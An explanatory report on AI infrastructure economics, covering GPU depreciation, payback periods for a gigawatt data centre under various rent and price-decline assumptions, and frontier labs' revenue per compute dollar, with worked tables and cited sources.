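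The old chip's purchase price doesn't affect the decision to replace it because the owner can't get that money back. Suppose an old rack still brings in $12 a year after operating costs. A new rack with the same power draw costs $100, or $26.40 a year when spread over five years at 10% interest. If the new rack brings in $35 a year, it leaves $8.60 after that cost, so the owner earns more by keeping the old one. If a shortage raises the new rack's income to $45, it leaves $18.60, and replacing the old rack earns more, unless the shortage also raises the old rack's income by more than $6.60.

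*GPU Useful Life*, an unsigned analysis, estimates that each new generation of chips does three to four times as much work per watt, which makes a chip two generations old 9 to 16 times less efficient than a current one. If so, an owner short of power should already have replaced every A100, since the B200 is two generations newer.

Rents suggest a much smaller gap. In December the B200 rented for $6.62 to $8.92 an hour, against $1.02 to $1.58 for the A100 in September. Nvidia rates the two chips at about 1,000 watts and 400 watts, so the B200 earned roughly 1.7 to 3.5 times as much per watt. Customers evidently don't value the extra speed in full, perhaps because many tasks don't use it or programs written for the A100 still run well on that chip. B200 owners also have to recover the purchase price out of that margin, while many A100 owners have already recovered theirs.

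Owners often keep old chips busy by giving them less demanding work. MBI Deep Dives describes an A100 bought in 2021 to train models, moved in 2024 to answering users' requests quickly, and then in 2026 to large batch jobs where speed matters little. It estimates that this extends the chip's economic life from two years to six or seven. Owners charge less after each move, so the later years add less to payback than the first.

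Installed chips are hard to move. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that owners rarely dismantle an installed rack, and that CoreWeave's loan agreements don't allow it to sell its GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. When a customer's contract ends, the owner must therefore choose between signing a new contract and leaving the rack idle while it still has power. This makes early replacement less likely, but it also weakens the owner's position in negotiating the next price.

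### Whether the money arrives early

Zeoli accepts the six-year life but argues that companies spread the cost wrongly within it. His example is an H100 bought in the second half of 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network. The owner rents it out for 70% of its hours, at spot prices for the first three years and at $2.35 an hour from the fourth. The chip earns half of its six-year income in the first two years, but straight-line depreciation is $6,667 every year.

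The result depends heavily on the price used, and few large customers paid spot prices in 2023. The second column below uses the midpoints of SemiAnalysis' one-year contract price ranges for the same chip. The running cost is again $0.40 an hour, and the customer pays for every hour.

| Year | Spot prices, 70% of hours sold (Zeoli) | One-year contracts, all hours sold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,500 | $22,600 |
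| 2 | $17,800 | $14,000 |
| 3 | $14,700 | $11,400 |
| 4 to 6, each | about $12,000 | about $17,100 |
| Six-year total | about $101,000 | about $99,000 |
| Share earned in first two years | 50% | 37% |
| Simple payback | 1.4 years | 2.3 years |

The totals are nearly equal, but the contract owner's income is much less concentrated in the early years, and it recovers in the fourth year because rents rose in 2026. Both columns assume that rent stays at $2.35 until 2029. If rents fell 18% a year after the fourth year, both owners would earn less in the last two years, so a larger share of their income would come from the earlier years.

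A chip rented out on a five-year contract at a fixed price earns the same amount each year rather than more at the start, so straight-line depreciation matches its income well until the contract ends. Large labs rent most of their capacity this way, so Zeoli's criticism applies better to owners who rent out chips by the hour than to the companies with the most chips.

Zeoli proposes sum-of-years-digits depreciation, which charges 6/21 of the cost in the first year, 5/21 in the second and so on down to 1/21. For the $40,000 chip, that means $11,400 in year one and $1,900 in year six. The method would matter most for a growing company, because most of its chips are young and so in their highest-earning years. Zeoli calculates that straight-line depreciation equals 40% of net cash in a fleet of constant size but only 31% in one growing 50% a year, so growth adds nine points to the profit margin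 for as long as it lasts.

With the one-year contract prices, the same calculation gives 40% and 38%, a difference of two points. Growth therefore makes margins look better than they are, but for most large owners probably by much less than Zeoli's figure.

Lenders also have to estimate how long chips will keep earning, because the chips are often their security. Zeoli reports that borrowers repay loans secured on GPUs over three to five years, within the term of the customer's contract. Cape Fear Advisors found that CoreWeave's lenders accept straight-line depreciation over six years with no resale value at the end. Both can be true if lenders value the equipment on the six-year schedule but require repayment sooner.

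CoreWeave signed a contract in August 2026 that keeps some A100s rented until 2029, nine years after the chip's launch. This is good evidence that old chips can be rented to a second customer, but it is one contract from a year of shortage, and Zeoli doesn't give its price. A payback estimate is safer if it counts the rent in the first contract in full and treats any later rent as a separate forecast at a lower price.

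## Calculating the payback period of a one-gigawatt data centre

Published payback periods for a one-gigawatt data centre range from one year to ten. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's adviser on AI, estimated on social media that such a site costs about $50 billion, brings in $25–30 billion a year and uses $1–2 billion of electricity a year. He concluded that it pays back in about two years. A reply put the payback period nearer ten years, according to *Yield-on-cost vs. payback* (2026), a page in a research wiki on data-centre spending.

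The reply objected that Sacks had counted gross revenue, and said an owner keeps only about 10% of the data centre's cost each year after paying for staff, maintenance and taxes. Property investors call this percentage the yield on cost, and at 10% the payback period is ten years. The wiki's front page, *AI Capex & Datacenters*, adds that large developers such as Equinix and Digital Realty plan on roughly this return.

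Operating costs can't explain the gap between the two-year and ten-year payback estimates. The wiki's estimate for these costs is $3–5 billion a year, including power. Subtracting them from Sacks's revenue figure leaves $20–27 billion a year, for a payback period of 1.9 to 2.5 years. A ten-year payback would require the owner to keep only $5 billion a year. The wiki's compromise estimate of three to four years also deducts depreciation, which counts the cost of the chips twice.

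The shortest payback estimate is by Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, three economists at the Bank of Italy. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), they calculated the payback period for a single rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips together with its share of the building.

| Input, per rack | Amount |
|---|---|
| Server rack | $3.00 million |
| Land and building | $0.36 million |
| Electrical systems | $0.53 million |
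| Cooling | $0.38 million |
| Other | $0.24 million |
| **Total cost** | **about $4.5 million** |
| Yearly rent at October 2025 list prices | $6.6 million (CoreWeave), $6.7 million (Amazon), $10.1 million (Oracle) |
| Yearly running cost | $0.19 million, of which $0.105 million is electricity |

These inputs give a payback period of 5.5 to 8.5 months. The economists rounded this up to about a year because they had left out idle time, failed chips, company overheads and discounts on long contracts. They thought none of these would change the answer radically.

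Discounts would probably lengthen the payback period. Dividing a rack's annual rents by its 72 chips and the 8,760 hours in a year gives $10.50 to $16 per GPU-hour, while a typical one-year contract for the older H100 cost $1.70 an hour at the time. If the rack earned $3 per GPU-hour and sold 70% of its hours, it would pay for itself in four years.

### The cost of a gigawatt and the number of chips in it

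Epoch AI models a site with one gigawatt of power available to the computing equipment. A US hyperscaler owns the site, fills it with GB200 racks and runs it on grid power. The model gives a total cost of $8.5 billion a year. It converts the price of each asset to an annual cost by multiplying it by a capital recovery factor, the share of the price that the owner must earn each year to recover it plus a return. The factor is 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for the building and its equipment.

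An upfront cost of $38 billion and running costs of $0.9 billion a year fit that total if about $24 billion goes on servers and networking and $14 billion on the building and power connection:

0.24 × $24 billion + 0.13 × $14 billion + $0.9 billion ≈ $8.5 billion a year

The split between $24 billion and $14 billion is inferred from the published factors. It is close to the split in *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), where computing equipment makes up two-thirds of the cost and buildings and power make up one-third.

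Electricity accounts for most of the running cost. Epoch AI assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, adds 14% for cooling and other overheads, and assumes that the equipment draws 71% of its maximum power on average. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, this comes to about $0.59 billion. The rest of the running cost is for maintenance, staff, water and taxes other than income tax. The 71% of maximum power is close to the 70% of hours sold in the calculations below only by coincidence.

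Van Nieuwerburgh puts the power draw of a rack of 72 GB300s, the successor to the GB200, at 142 kilowatts. One gigawatt of computing equipment is therefore about 7,040 racks, or 507,000 chips, so 500,000 is a reasonable round number. If the gigawatt were the whole site's power, the total would be about 423,000 chips.

Some published estimates assume far more chips. *1 GW AI data center economics are mostly a sensitivity table*, an investor's post, estimates annual revenue of about $7 billion in its low case and about $17 billion in its middle case. The middle case assumes 750,000 GPUs, which would require each rack to draw no more than 96 kilowatts. With 500,000 GPUs and the same other assumptions (85% of GPU-hours sold at $3 each), annual revenue would be about $11 billion.

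Estimates of the upfront cost also differ. Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $41 billion per gigawatt of total power is equivalent to about $49 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. This is higher than the Bank of Italy paper's estimate partly because he assumes that racks cost about $4 million each, rather than $3 million. Raising the cost from $38 billion to $50 billion would lengthen every constant-price payback period below by about a third.

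### Payback at a constant price

At 70% utilisation, 500,000 chips sell 500,000 × 8,760 × 0.70 ≈ 3.07 billion GPU-hours a year. The payback period is then:

Payback = $38 billion ÷ (3.07 billion × price − $0.9 billion)

| Price per GPU-hour | Yearly revenue | Cash after running costs | Payback | Yearly return over six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6.00 | $18.4 billion | $17.5 billion | 2.2 years | 40% |
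| $3.00 | $9.2 billion | $8.3 billion | 4.6 years | 8% |
| $1.50 | $4.6 billion | $3.7 billion | 10.3 years | a loss |

Rents for Nvidia chips ranged from below $1.50 to above $6 an hour between October 2025 and December 2026, so all three prices are realistic. Halving the price more than doubles the payback period, because running costs stay the same.

Dividing Epoch AI's yearly total of $8.5 billion by 3.07 billion hours gives $2.77 per GPU-hour, the lowest price that covers all costs, including the return to investors. If the chips last only three years, the yearly cost rises to about $13 billion and the price to $4.24. If they last seven years, the cost falls to about $7 billion and the price to $2.28. An owner charging $3 therefore earns an adequate return only if the chips last about as long as the cloud companies assume.

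Large customers usually pay for all the hours they reserve, so yearly rent per gigawatt is a more reliable way to value their contracts. The wiki puts CoreWeave's revenue at roughly $8 billion per gigawatt. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026), in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, estimate that OpenAI pays Microsoft about $14 billion, and that SpaceX can charge $30–50 billion for capacity it delivers within months. Another investor's post, *Anthropic paying spaceXai $24b in revenue per nameplate GW*, puts SpaceX's existing deal with Anthropic at $24 billion per gigawatt of nameplate capacity.

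| Rent | Yearly rent per gigawatt | Equivalent price per GPU-hour | Payback on $38 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, average | $8 billion | $1.83 | 5.4 years |
| OpenAI to Microsoft | $14 billion | $3.20 | 2.9 years |
| Anthropic to SpaceX | $24 billion | $5.48 | 1.6 years |
| SpaceX, for fast delivery | $30–50 billion | $6.85–11.42 | 0.8–1.3 years |

The payback periods for SpaceX depend heavily on what its sites cost. The investor's post puts them at $29 billion per gigawatt, which Anthropic's rent would repay in about 15 months. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues use $50 billion and still expect SpaceX to recover it in less than a year, though their own figures give 1.0 to 1.7 years after running costs. In either case, SpaceX needs Anthropic to stay long enough to repay the cost, and from early 2027 Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice.

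### Payback when the price falls

An owner who rents out capacity by the hour can't count on a constant price. The next table keeps utilisation at 70% and lowers the price by 30% each year.

| Year | Price | Cash | Running total | Price | Cash | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.00 | $17.5 billion | $17.5 billion | $3.00 | $8.3 billion | $8.3 billion |
| 2 | $4.20 | $12.0 billion | $29.5 billion | $2.10 | $5.5 billion | $13.8 billion |
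| 3 | $2.94 | $8.1 billion | $37.6 billion | $1.47 | $3.6 billion | $17.4 billion |
| 4 | $2.06 | $5.4 billion | $43.0 billion | $1.03 | $2.3 billion | $19.7 billion |
| 5 | $1.44 | $3.5 billion | $46.5 billion | $0.72 | $1.3 billion | $21.0 billion |
| 6 | $1.01 | $2.2 billion | $48.7 billion | $0.50 | $0.6 billion | $21.7 billion |

If the price starts at $6, the site pays back in 3.1 years, and the cash from six years gives a return of about 11% a year, which is small for a business whose price falls by five-sixths. If the price starts at $3, the owner never recovers the $38 billion. Cumulative cash peaks at about $21.8 billion in year 7, after which the rent no longer covers the running costs.

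Whether 30% is too pessimistic depends on which price the owner receives. SemiAnalysis's composite index for the H100 fell by about 30% a year between the second half of 2023 and March 2026. One-year H100 contracts fell by only about 9% a year over the same period, partly because of the shortage in early 2026. Zeoli's estimate for the A100 was 18%.

| Starting price | No fall | 9% a year | 18% a year | 30% a year |
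|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6.00 | 2.2 years | 2.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.1 years |
| $3.00 | 4.6 years | 5.8 years | never | never |
| $1.50 | 10.3 years | never | never | never |

If the price starts at $6, how fast it falls has little effect on the payback period, because the owner collects most of the money in the first two or three years. An owner starting at $3 may never recover the cost if the price falls quickly, and recovers it within six years only if the price falls by less than 10% a year.

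A low price under a long contract can be safer than a higher price without one. If a customer pays $3 per chip for every hour of the year under a five-year contract, the site brings in $12.2 billion a year after running costs and pays back in 3.1 years, the same as with the $6 price that falls 30% a year. But the contract returns about 18% a year over its five years, and the owner can still rent out the chips afterwards.

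### Tax, interest, delay and the value of the building

The 11% return does not account for several things a real owner would face. The table shows the effect of changing one at a time, starting from the case where the price begins at $6 and falls 30% a year.

| Change | Payback | Yearly return over six years of operation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 years | 11% |
| 21% income tax, with the cost deducted evenly over six years | 3.8 years | 8% |
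| 8% interest on the whole cost | 4.5 years | 11% before interest |
| Opening a year late, first price still $6 | 4.1 years | 8% |
| Opening a year late, first price $4.20 | never | a loss |
| Building sold for $9.8 billion after six years | 3.1 years | 17% |

The effect of income tax depends on when the owner can deduct the cost. The table uses 21%, the US federal rate on company profits, and assumes that the owner can set the site's later losses against profits elsewhere. If the owner could instead deduct the full $38 billion at once, as US rules currently allow for most equipment, tax would reduce the cost and every later receipt by the same 21%, so the payback period and the return would be the same as without tax. A neocloud with no other profits benefits much less from an early deduction than Microsoft does.

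The table's interest figures are based on the owner borrowing the entire $38 billion at 8% and using all the site's cash to repay it. That rate is between the 6.581% that investors receive on bonds for Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana and the higher rates that some neoclouds pay. Neoclouds' cost of capital is 5–15%, according to the wiki. At 15%, the site's cash would never repay the loan.

Opening a year late is the most damaging change if the price keeps falling in the meantime. The owner misses the year at $6, which would have brought in $17.5 billion, and gains a sixth year that brings in only $1.3 billion. Total cash falls from $48.7 billion to $32.5 billion, which is less than the cost of the site. The loss is smaller if the owner hasn't yet bought the chips, because only the $14 billion spent on the building and power connection sits idle.

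The last row of the table assumes that the owner sells the building after six years for 70% of its $14 billion cost. The payback period stays at 3.1 years because the sale comes later, but the return rises by about six percentage points. The case that starts at $3 would still lose money, because the sale raises the total to only $31.5 billion. In the case that opens late at $4.20, the sale turns the loss into a return of just under 3% a year, less than the interest on any of the loans above.

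A resale value of 70% may be generous. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that many existing data centres cannot take today's AI racks without extensive refitting, and the same could happen to today's buildings when racks draw more power. The calculations give the chips no resale value after six years.

### Shell, chips and AI services

The ten-year figure is realistic for a company that rents out data-centre buildings but doesn't own the chips inside them. Digital Realty builds data-centre shells (the building with its power and cooling) and rents them to companies that install their own servers. At the end of 2025 it had $10 billion of sites under construction with 769 megawatts of capacity, or about $13 billion per gigawatt. It expected a yield on cost of 11.9%, which gives a payback of 8.4 years. Rent typically rises 3–4% a year over a lease of 10 to 15 years, which would shorten the payback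 to about seven and a half years.

Other estimates of shell costs are similar. *Financing the Data Center Boom*, by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, gives $8–14 billion per gigawatt. MTS's *Follow the risk* puts Meta's Hyperion site at about $27 billion for two gigawatts, or $13.5 billion per gigawatt. *Yield-on-cost vs. payback* treats Hyperion as a single gigawatt and so gets twice the cost per gigawatt.

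A yield of 10–12% is enough for a building that lasts for decades, but not for chips. An owner who earned 10% a year on chips with a six-year life would get back only 60% of what they cost. The reply to Sacks therefore can't be right about the whole $50 billion, most of which is for computing equipment.

Splitting the $38 billion site between two owners makes the difference clearer. In the next table, a property company owns the shell and charges a net rent of 11.9% of the shell's cost. A cloud company rents the shell, fills it with chips and sells 70% of their hours at a constant $3 each. The last row compares the revenue that a frontier lab would earn from its own customers with those hours to the cost of the site.

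| Revenue and cost compared | Upfront cost | Yearly revenue | Yearly costs | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell owner | $14 billion | $1.7 billion, net | None | 8.4 years |
| Chip owner, renting the shell | $24 billion | $9.2 billion | $2.6 billion | 3.6 years |
| One company owning the shell and chips | $38 billion | $9.2 billion | $0.9 billion | 4.6 years |
| Lab's revenue against the whole site | $38 billion | $19.1 billion | $0.9 billion | 2.1 years |

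All four rows describe the same site, chips and rental price. The last row assumes that the lab earns $2.07 for each dollar it spends on compute, as Anthropic did in the second quarter of 2026. Its payback of 2.1 years is almost exactly what Sacks calculated, but nobody receives that return, because the lab has to pay its staff and other costs out of the $19.1 billion and the owner of the site receives only the $9.2 billion in rent.

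Sacks's revenue figure also looks more like a lab's sales than a data centre's rent. To earn $25–30 billion a year from 500,000 chips, an owner would have to charge $5.71 to $6.85 per chip for every hour of the year, or $8.15 to $9.78 if 70% of the hours were sold. In early March 2026, five months after his post, the B200 rented for $2.31 an hour. A lab could reach his figure more easily. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt costs about $12 billion a year to rent at $3 per GPU-hour. At Anthropic's ratio of revenue to compute spending, that gigawatt would support about $25 billion of sales a year.

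Estimates of revenue per gigawatt are far higher when analysts count only the computing that serves customers. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues simulated the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models on GB300 chips and found that a gigawatt could earn more than $100 billion a year at the prices the labs charge software developers. They also cite a leaked investor call in which DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, put the payback period of its GPUs at ten months. Tunguz estimates Anthropic's actual revenue in 2026 at about $50 billion per gigawatt, against a compute cost of $10–15 billion. Yet Anthropic's operating margin was only about 5% in its first profitable quarter, because it spent most of the difference on training runs and staff.

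The simulated revenue of $100 billion also depends on customers paying full price for everything the chips produce. *The Inference Payback* (Bajarin, 2026) lists uses that take up the same computing capacity but earn less or nothing, such as free consumer questions, discounted batch jobs and a company's own tests. If half the capacity went to free or internal use, revenue would fall to $50 billion, but the site would cost the same.

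Microsoft comes closest to collecting both the rent and the service revenue. It owns data centres and has the right to sell OpenAI's models without paying to train them, and in April 2026 it stopped sharing 20% of the revenue with OpenAI. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues therefore expect Microsoft to earn several times more from a gigawatt by selling the models itself than the $14 billion it gets by renting the capacity to OpenAI. The comparison is fair for new capacity, but it leaves out the more than $13 billion that Microsoft invested in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, partly to gain rights to its models.

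When a company uses its own chips, as Meta does for advertising, an analyst has to assign a price to each GPU-hour to calculate the payback period. The site appears to pay back in 2.2 years at $6 a GPU-hour and in 4.6 years at $3, although the company spends the same money and runs the same advertisements in both cases.

Forecasts for the whole industry can also produce a ten-year figure, because they include spending on new sites that have barely begun to earn. SiliconANGLE's *AI factories face a long payback period but trillions in upside* (2025) projected that data-centre operators and model builders would need a decade or more to break even, with nearly $4 trillion of spending by 2030 against just under $2 trillion of AI revenue. The spending includes sites that open in 2029 and 2030. A growing industry can therefore remain in deficit for ten years even if each of its data centres recovers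 its cost in four.

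## Judging whether a frontier lab earns back its compute

A frontier lab has to earn back the cost of the computing it used for research and training before a model had any customers, rather than the cost of a rack or a building. The model is an asset because the lab can charge for access to it, but answering each request takes additional computing. A better rival may also appear within months, whereas even the harshest critics of the cloud companies' accounting estimate a GPU's useful life at two or three years.

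In its accounts, a cloud company spreads the cost of a rack over its assumed life, while a lab normally records the whole cost of training a model at once, as companies do with most research. If the lab trains a larger model every year, it reports a lower profit than it would if it could spread the cost. The difference depends on how long models keep their value.

### Anthropic's revenue per compute dollar

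Anthropic publishes a ratio it calls compute efficiency, which is revenue divided by compute and infrastructure expense. The ratio was 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, which is the source of the claim that the company earns over $2 for each dollar of compute. Lorica (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO* that the expense covers training new models as well as answering customers' requests.

The ratio for the whole first half is lower, at $1.82 of revenue per compute dollar. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports revenue of $16.286 billion and compute and infrastructure costs of $8.945 billion. The table's figures for the third quarter of 2026 come from Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investor-research profile, and several of the other rows come from subtracting one published period from another.

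| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per compute dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.33 billion | $0.50 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.38 billion | $2.05 billion | $0.68 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $2.04 billion | about $3.0 billion | about $0.70 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.73 billion | $3.39 billion | $1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | $5.56 billion | $2.08 |
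| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | $1.72 |

Compute efficiency differs from gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears* that Anthropic's gross margin is 80%, excluding the cost of training. If that margin held in the second quarter, serving customers cost about $2.3 billion, and most of the other $3.2 billion of compute went on research and training. Anthropic would then have earned revenue of $5 for each dollar it spent serving customers, $2.08 for each dollar of compute and $1.09 for each dollar of operating cost. The $5 figure is useful for judging whether extra usage makes money, but only the $1.09 figure accounts for staff and the company's other costs.

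In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, about half of its total compute. It attributes most of the fall in its margin to this, because short-term capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. If short-term capacity cost about 50% more, the premium would explain nearly all of the fall in revenue per dollar of compute from $2.08 to $1.72. In that case, the ratio should recover as cheaper long-term capacity becomes available.

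The second quarter may also have looked unusually good. SpaceX charged Anthropic a reduced rate in May and June, according to the newsletter Analytics Drift, which cites SpaceX's prospectus. Two months at the full rate of $1.25 billion a month would have cost $2.5 billion, so a 39% discount would account for the quarter's entire operating profit of $974 million. A newsletter is a weak source for such an important figure, but leases often include a discount while the customer moves in.

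Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts also reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Without them, revenue would have grown about 52% instead of 47%. Compute expense rose by $4.3 billion and revenue by $5.4 billion over the same period, so each extra dollar of compute came with only about $1.25 of extra revenue. Some of that compute probably trained models that had not yet gone on sale.

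### From an $80.7 billion loss to positive cash flow

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but it took in more cash than it spent. The table starts from the net loss and adds back one group of items at a time.

| First half of 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| **Net loss** | **−80.75** |
| Change in the value of convertible notes and similar financing | +72.39 |
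| Other items outside operations | +7.67 |
| **Operating loss** | **−0.69** |
| Stock-based pay and non-cash donations | +2.31 |
| **Adjusted operating profit** | **1.62** |
| Timing of payments, interest and other differences | +2.31 |
| **Cash from operations** | **3.93** |
| Capital expenditure | −0.48 |
| **Free cash flow** | **3.45** |

Of the $104 billion that Anthropic lost in the first nine months, $94 billion came from an accounting adjustment on convertible notes, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). A convertible note is a loan that the investor can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends $100 through a note that converts into ten shares worth $10 each, and the shares then rise to $40. The note is now worth $400, and the company records a $300 loss without paying anyone. The cost falls on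 the other shareholders, who own a smaller part of the company than if it had raised the $100 by selling shares at $40. This loss is unrelated to whether the models make money.

The reported operating profit and operating loss cover different periods. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter after losing about $1.67 billion in the first, which gives the $693 million loss for the half. It lost another $567 million in the third quarter, after $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes those charges and stock-based pay, was 19% in the second quarter and 15% in the third. Stock-based pay uses no cash but reduces existing shareholders' stakes, and a lab that had to pay the same people in cash would look less profitable by this measure.

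Cash from operations was even higher. Anthropic earns interest on its large cash balance, and the rest of the gap probably comes from customers paying before Anthropic pays its suppliers. A payback estimate can include the interest only while the cash lasts, and the early payments only while the business grows.

These figures give a rough payback period for the whole company. Mowshowitz counts $141 billion raised and $131 billion on hand, so Anthropic had used about $10 billion since it was founded in 2021. At the first half's rate of free cash flow, $6.9 billion a year, it would recover that $10 billion in about a year and a half. This estimate makes Anthropic's finances look better than they are because its suppliers paid for most of the hardware and have yet to earn that money back from the rent Anthropic pays.

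Anthropic's profit and cash figures will be harder to compare with past ones once its own leased racks start running. If Anthropic treats those contracts as finance leases, operating profit will exclude the interest on them, which could be about $36 billion over five years, judging by the gap between the two published values of its TPU leases. Free cash flow would also exclude the repayments. Operating margin and revenue per compute dollar would look better than if Anthropic paid the same money as cloud rent.

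### OpenAI's figures, and which numbers an auditor has checked

OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion in the third quarter, roughly 50% more than in the second. Its operating loss still grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. *OpenAI Is Burning $45 Billion This Year, 80% More Than It Planned* (Ehsan, 2026) puts the loss at $13.5 billion including stock-based pay, so the $10.9 billion presumably excludes it.

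| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | about +$2.5 billion | −$10.9 billion |
| Adjusted cost per dollar of revenue | $0.85 | about $2.09 |
| Operating result including stock-based pay | −$0.6 billion | −$13.5 billion |

OpenAI's adjusted costs fell from about $2.50 per dollar of revenue in the second quarter to $2.09 in the third. But the sums are now so large that its loss still grew.

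OpenAI is on course to use $45 billion of cash in 2026, according to a December report by The Information that Ehsan describes. OpenAI had forecast $25 billion in February and has not confirmed the new figure. It used only $3.7 billion in the first quarter, so the other three would have to average nearly $14 billion each. Tougher competition and spending on infrastructure, a custom chip and a planned consumer device contributed to the overrun. OpenAI has more than $100 billion in cash and expects to use another $40 billion in 2027. At that rate, the money would last about two and a half years.

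A year earlier, the two labs' ratios of revenue to compute spending were closer. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Its net loss was $60.4 billion. Close to half of its costs went to Microsoft, its main supplier of compute, so OpenAI earned roughly $0.77 for each dollar it paid Microsoft. Anthropic earned about $0.62 per compute dollar that year. The comparison is loose because OpenAI also had other suppliers and Microsoft's bill may have covered more than compute, but it suggests that a lab's ratio can change a great deal in a few quarters.

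Auditors have checked only the annual figures. Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion is audited because US rules require audited annual accounts in a prospectus. Its 2026 figures, including those for the first half, are unaudited, and the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the prospectus is incomplete and may change. OpenAI's 2025 accounts are audited, but the journalist Ed Zitron made them public, and the Financial Times then verified them. OpenAI's quarterly figures for 2026 come from press reports of what it told investors. Each company defines compute efficiency and adjusted profit for itself, so another lab's version could include different costs.

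### When every model is profitable and the company isn't

A lab can lose money every year even if each of its models earns back its training cost, because the income from each model goes towards training the next one, which costs several times as much. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made this argument in interviews.

Suppose a lab trains a model for $100 in year 1 and sells it throughout year 2. Customers pay $300 and the computing to serve them costs $100, which leaves $200, twice the training cost. The second and third models each cost three times as much to train as the one before and earn three times as much.

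| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model on sale | none | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
| Revenue | 0 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 |
| Cost of serving customers | 0 | 100 | 300 | 900 |
| Cost of training the next model | 100 | 300 | 900 | 0 if the lab stops |
| **Cash for the year** | **−100** | **−100** | **−300** | **+1,800** |
| Running total | −100 | −200 | −500 | +1,300 |

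Each model repays its training cost six months after launch. The company loses more in year 3 than in year 2, and if it trained a fourth model for $2,700 it would lose $900 in year 4. From year 2 onwards, the cash for each year follows a simple rule:

Cash = training cost of the current model × (*m* − *g*)

Here *m* is the cash a model returns for each dollar spent training it, and *g* is the cost of training the next model as a multiple of the cost of training this one. The lab loses money whenever *g* exceeds *m*, as in the example, where *g* is three and *m* is two. Staff and other overheads would increase the loss.

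Anthropic's accounts fit the argument fairly well. At an 80% gross margin, it would have had about $13.0 billion left after serving customers in the first half of 2026. Its other non-compute costs were about $8.0 billion, which leaves $5.0 billion. All its compute in 2025 cost about $7.3 billion, which it would recover in about nine months at that rate. This estimate favours the argument in one respect, because some of the half's revenue came from models that Anthropic trained in 2026.

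The test needs more guesswork for OpenAI. If the roughly $17 billion it paid Microsoft in 2025 was all for compute, and half of it went on research and training, as Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's compute as a whole, then research and training cost about $8.5 billion. Serving customers would have cost the same, or 65 cents of each dollar of revenue. At that rate, the $35 billion of revenue that OpenAI expects for 2026 would leave about $12 billion before staff costs, or 1.4 times what it spent on research and training compute in 2025. Revenue from OpenAI's models may therefore cover their training compute, but its accounts don't show that it also covers the company's other costs.

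### Three ways the argument fails

The lab spends $900 of its $1,300 training budget on the third model, so the outcome depends mostly on how well that model sells. In the next table, only the third model changes.

| Third model | Revenue | Serving cost | Profit after training | Profit on all three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 2,700 | 900 | +900 | +1,300 |
| Revenue stays at the second model's level | 900 | 300 | −300 | +100 |
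| A rival replaces it after six months | 1,350 | 450 | 0 | +400 |
| Prices fall by a third, usage unchanged | 1,800 | 900 | 0 | +400 |
| All three at once | 300 | 150 | −750 | −350 |

Slower growth hurts the lab most because it chose the size of the third model before it knew how many customers would want it. Profits from the first two models barely cover a third released just as growth stops.

Lower prices can bring in more usage, but each extra request costs money to serve. After the one-third price cut in the example, the lab keeps half as much per request, so usage would have to double to bring in the same cash after serving costs. That would take twice the computing unless the lab finds a cheaper way to serve requests. An efficient lab can withstand larger cuts. With an 80% gross margin, the same one-third cut would lower the cash per request by about 42% instead of 50%.

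A shorter commercial life for a model is harder to see in a lab's accounts because total revenue can rise as customers move from the old model to the lab's new one. Measuring it takes data on each model.

### How fast models lose their value

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, calculated the revenue of AI models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between models from nearly every lab by changing one line of text. For each model, they multiplied the tokens customers used by the model developer's listed prices. They rebuilt OpenRouter's weekly history from 437 archived copies of its pages and used its official data feed for the most recent weeks. They linked these data to scores, prices and release dates from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing organisation. The linked data cover 358 model versions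 from 41 model developers between February 2024 and October 2026.

A version's underlying model doesn't change after release, so any loss of revenue share must have an outside cause. The economists tracked 62 "frontier" versions, each among the most capable tenth at launch. They measured from four weeks after launch, to skip the period when customers are still adopting a model. The typical version lost half its revenue share in 12 weeks and three-quarters in 20, and a year later it kept about 4%.

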